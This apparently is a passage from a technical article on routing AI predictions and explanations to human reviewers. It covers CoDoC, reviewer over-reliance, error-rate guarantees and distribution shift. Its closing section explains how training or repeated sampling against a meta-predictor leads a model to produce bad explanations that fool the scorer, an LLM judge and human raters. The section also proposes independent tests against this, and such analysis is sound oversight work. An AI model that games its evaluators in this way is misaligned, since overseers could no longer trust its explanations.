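Double reading, the normal practice in Britain, uses two readers and sometimes a third opinion. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The reduction in false positives is closer to 20% when calculated from the rounded specificities in the table. The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of them with cancer. The second US test set had only about 30 cancers, so its sensitivities are much less certain.

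CoDoC also outperformed both the clinicians and the software for three of five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. For the other two, no rule based on the software's score could have improved significantly on both. Using the score to choose between them only helps if the clinician is more accurate at some scores and the software at others.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found a similar division in liver disease, where radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. Combining the two reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

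All of CoDoC's results come from historical records. The clinicians had read those scans in ordinary practice, where most patients are healthy. If hospitals used CoDoC, clinicians would receive mainly the ambiguous scans and would know the software had been unsure, which could change how they read them. Dvijotham and Cemgil say hospitals would need to study how clinicians interact with the AI before using it.

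### Four options for an explanation

A doubtful explanation leaves the operator more choices than a doubtful prediction does. The operator can accept it, compute a better one, ask a person, or show the prediction without an explanation. Suppose the penalty for showing a bad explanation is 10 and this one has an 80% chance of being sound, according to the trust score. This penalty and the ones below are invented.

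| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept the explanation | 10 × .20 = 2.0 |
| Compute a better one, which is still bad 4% of the time | 0.2 + 10 × .04 = 0.6 |
| Ask a person, who errs 5% of the time | 1 + 10 × .05 = 1.5 |
| Show the prediction alone | 3.0 |

More computation is the best choice here, and accepting would be better only if the trust score were above 0.94. Extra computation suits attributions that are inaccurate because they used too few samples. The system can also improve these attributions by blending low-compute and high-compute versions. For an activation oracle, the extra computation might mean sampling 20 answers instead of one.

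But more computation doesn't help if the better method has the same flaw, such as a misleading definition of a missing feature. If that method left 20% of these explanations bad, its cost would be 2.2, more than the cost of asking a person. The cost of showing the prediction alone varies even more. It may be close to zero for a user who only wants the answer, but prohibitive for a lender that has to state its reasons. Such a lender may have to withhold the prediction too, as REX does.

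A person is a good fallback when the doubt is about the explanation's plausibility or the prediction. Doubts about faithfulness require a test on the model, because people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

The calculation also depends on what the score measures. If a meta-predictor is trained on people's approval, a calibrated score of .95 means that people would approve 95% of such explanations. If a tenth of the approved explanations are unfaithful, 85.5% of the total are both approved and faithful. An operator who requires at least a .90 probability that an explanation is both should hand these cases over despite their high scores.

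### A reviewer who has already seen the explanation

Handing a case to a person works best if the person's judgment is independent of the model's. A reviewer who reads a persuasive explanation before looking at the case may repeat the model's mistake.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested whether bad explanations would make people warier of a model's predictions. In the study, 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Most saw a model's prediction, and some also saw a heat map explaining it. The predictions all came from one model. The heat maps came from that model, from another model trained to rely partly on the background, or from a random process that marked areas around the edge of the picture.

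| Shown to participants | Average error (years) | Rating of explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and real heat map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and heat map from the flawed model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random heat map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

In a study by Chu and colleagues, seeing a model's predictions helped people guess ages from faces, but the kind of heat map shown with them made no significant difference. The study measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. Faulty heat maps did not significantly reduce trust, even when the prediction was inaccurate. One participant who saw random heat maps noticed that the model recognized faces badly but went along with it because "the ages sound mostly correct".

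Bad explanations may still have affected trust in the experiment. The confidence interval for the random heat maps includes a shift in guesses of up to 1.48 years further from the model's, which would be a sizable loss of trust. Even so, an operator can't count on users to notice a bad explanation and correct for it. The results also suggest that showing the prediction alone would have worked nearly as well on this task.

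Newer studies separate over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses these definitions and describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice that they overrode (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The paper cautions that these results are not evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart.

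Those rates would make for a poor reviewer. Suppose the machine is right on 80% of the cases it hands over, and the reviewer, who sees its answers and explanations, behaves like the participants. The reviewer would reject 25.4% of the right answers and accept 62.3% of the wrong ones, for an error rate of

.80 × .254 + .20 × .623 = .33

Accepting every answer would give an error rate of .20. At these rates, the review would reduce errors only on cases where the machine was right less than about 60% of the time. Trained reviewers may do better, but if they will see the machine's output while they work, an operator should measure their error rate under that condition.

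If reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's, the operator gets an answer the machine has not influenced and can look more closely at cases where the two disagree. When Chu and colleagues tried this, people's final guesses were no more accurate (the average error was 8.5 years).

The form of the explanation may matter too. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. It also cites a finding that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A link to the relevant page of a medical record can do this, but a heat map usually can't because the user has nothing to check it against.

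### What a threshold can guarantee

An operator may want a limit on the error rate instead of the lowest average cost. Suppose the system accepts 300 new cases at a threshold fixed in advance, and a reliable check finds no errors. If the true error rate among accepted cases were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be

.99³⁰⁰ = .049

or just under 5%. Higher error rates would make a clean result even less likely. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

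About 300 accepted cases without an error can show that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 accepted cases without an error. If the check finds one error, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 cases.

The limit also applies only to the average error rate. If 30 of the 300 cases come from a rare group of patients, finding no errors among them shows only that the group's error rate is below about 9.5%, so a guarantee of 1% would mislead a user in that group.

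The threshold has to be fixed before the test. In Li's results, the 427 most confident answers contained no errors. This is encouraging, but the same calculation can't be used to put the error rate below 0.7%. The cutoff of 427 was chosen after looking at the test results, and the cases were not independent because several questions often concerned the same article.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns these requirements into a procedure for AI agents. An operator chooses the threshold on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on another. The agent passes only if the lower confidence limit on the whole system's reliability, including the cases that people handle, is above the target. If it fails, the operator can't adjust the threshold and retest it on the same cases.

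They applied this to 16 agents that audit hospital records, using 750 cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An agent's value therefore depends partly on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

If nobody has measured the reviewers' accuracy, the operator has to assume a value, and the guarantee holds only if that value is right. Chatrath and colleagues suggest also reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system would still pass. A hospital can then check whether its own staff meet that level.

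### Different cases, or a model that learns to pass

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose the error rate among accepted cases is 0.2% for ordinary scans and 8% for scans from an unusual machine, which make up 2% of accepted cases. The overall error rate is then about 0.36%, and a test on 300 accepted cases has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors. If a hospital installs more of the unusual machines and their share rises to 30%, the overall error rate rises to about 2.5%, which exceeds the 1% limit even though the base model, the meta-predictor and the threshold haven't changed.

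Distribution shift can also change the scores themselves. If unfamiliar cases get low scores, the system hands over more of them, and the operator can notice the problem from the drop in coverage. High scores on unfamiliar cases are more dangerous because errors increase while coverage stays the same. Li's model had an ECE of .017 on its test set, but Li did not measure its calibration on other kinds of documents or questions.

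The scores alone don't show this second problem, but an operator can find it by checking a random sample of accepted cases, including those with high scores. In the scanner example, checking 300 accepted cases after the change would almost certainly find at least one error. The cost rule would never select these cases for review, so the operator has to budget separately for checking them.

Training a model to get high scores from the meta-predictor also causes a distribution shift, because the meta-predictor learned from explanations that weren't optimized for its scores. The model will produce more of whatever the meta-predictor overrates, along with any real improvements.

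Even simple selection can do this. Suppose a model can produce a sound explanation in 90% of cases and only bad ones in the other 10%. The meta-predictor accepts 60% of sound explanations and 1% of bad ones. With one attempt per case, about 0.2% of accepted explanations are bad. Now let the model try up to 100 times and show the first explanation that passes. Nearly all of the cases with sound explanations will pass, but so will 63% of the others, since

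1 − .99¹⁰⁰ = .63

About 6.6% of accepted explanations will then be bad, more than 30 times the earlier share. This assumes that the meta-predictor's mistakes are independent across attempts. If it rejected the same bad explanation every time, retrying would not get that explanation accepted. Training does not depend on this independence, because it makes the model more likely to produce explanations that pass.

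Testing the trained model on new cases gives a valid estimate of its error rate if the grading is reliable. But the grader may share the meta-predictor's weaknesses. If the meta-predictor learned from labels supplied by a language-model judge, training can produce explanations that fool both, and a new test graded by the same judge may find no errors in 300 cases. Human raters can also be fooled if the model has learned to be persuasive. A safer test uses evidence that had no part in the training, such as a planted fact or a direct intervention on the model, and its results are kept out of later training.
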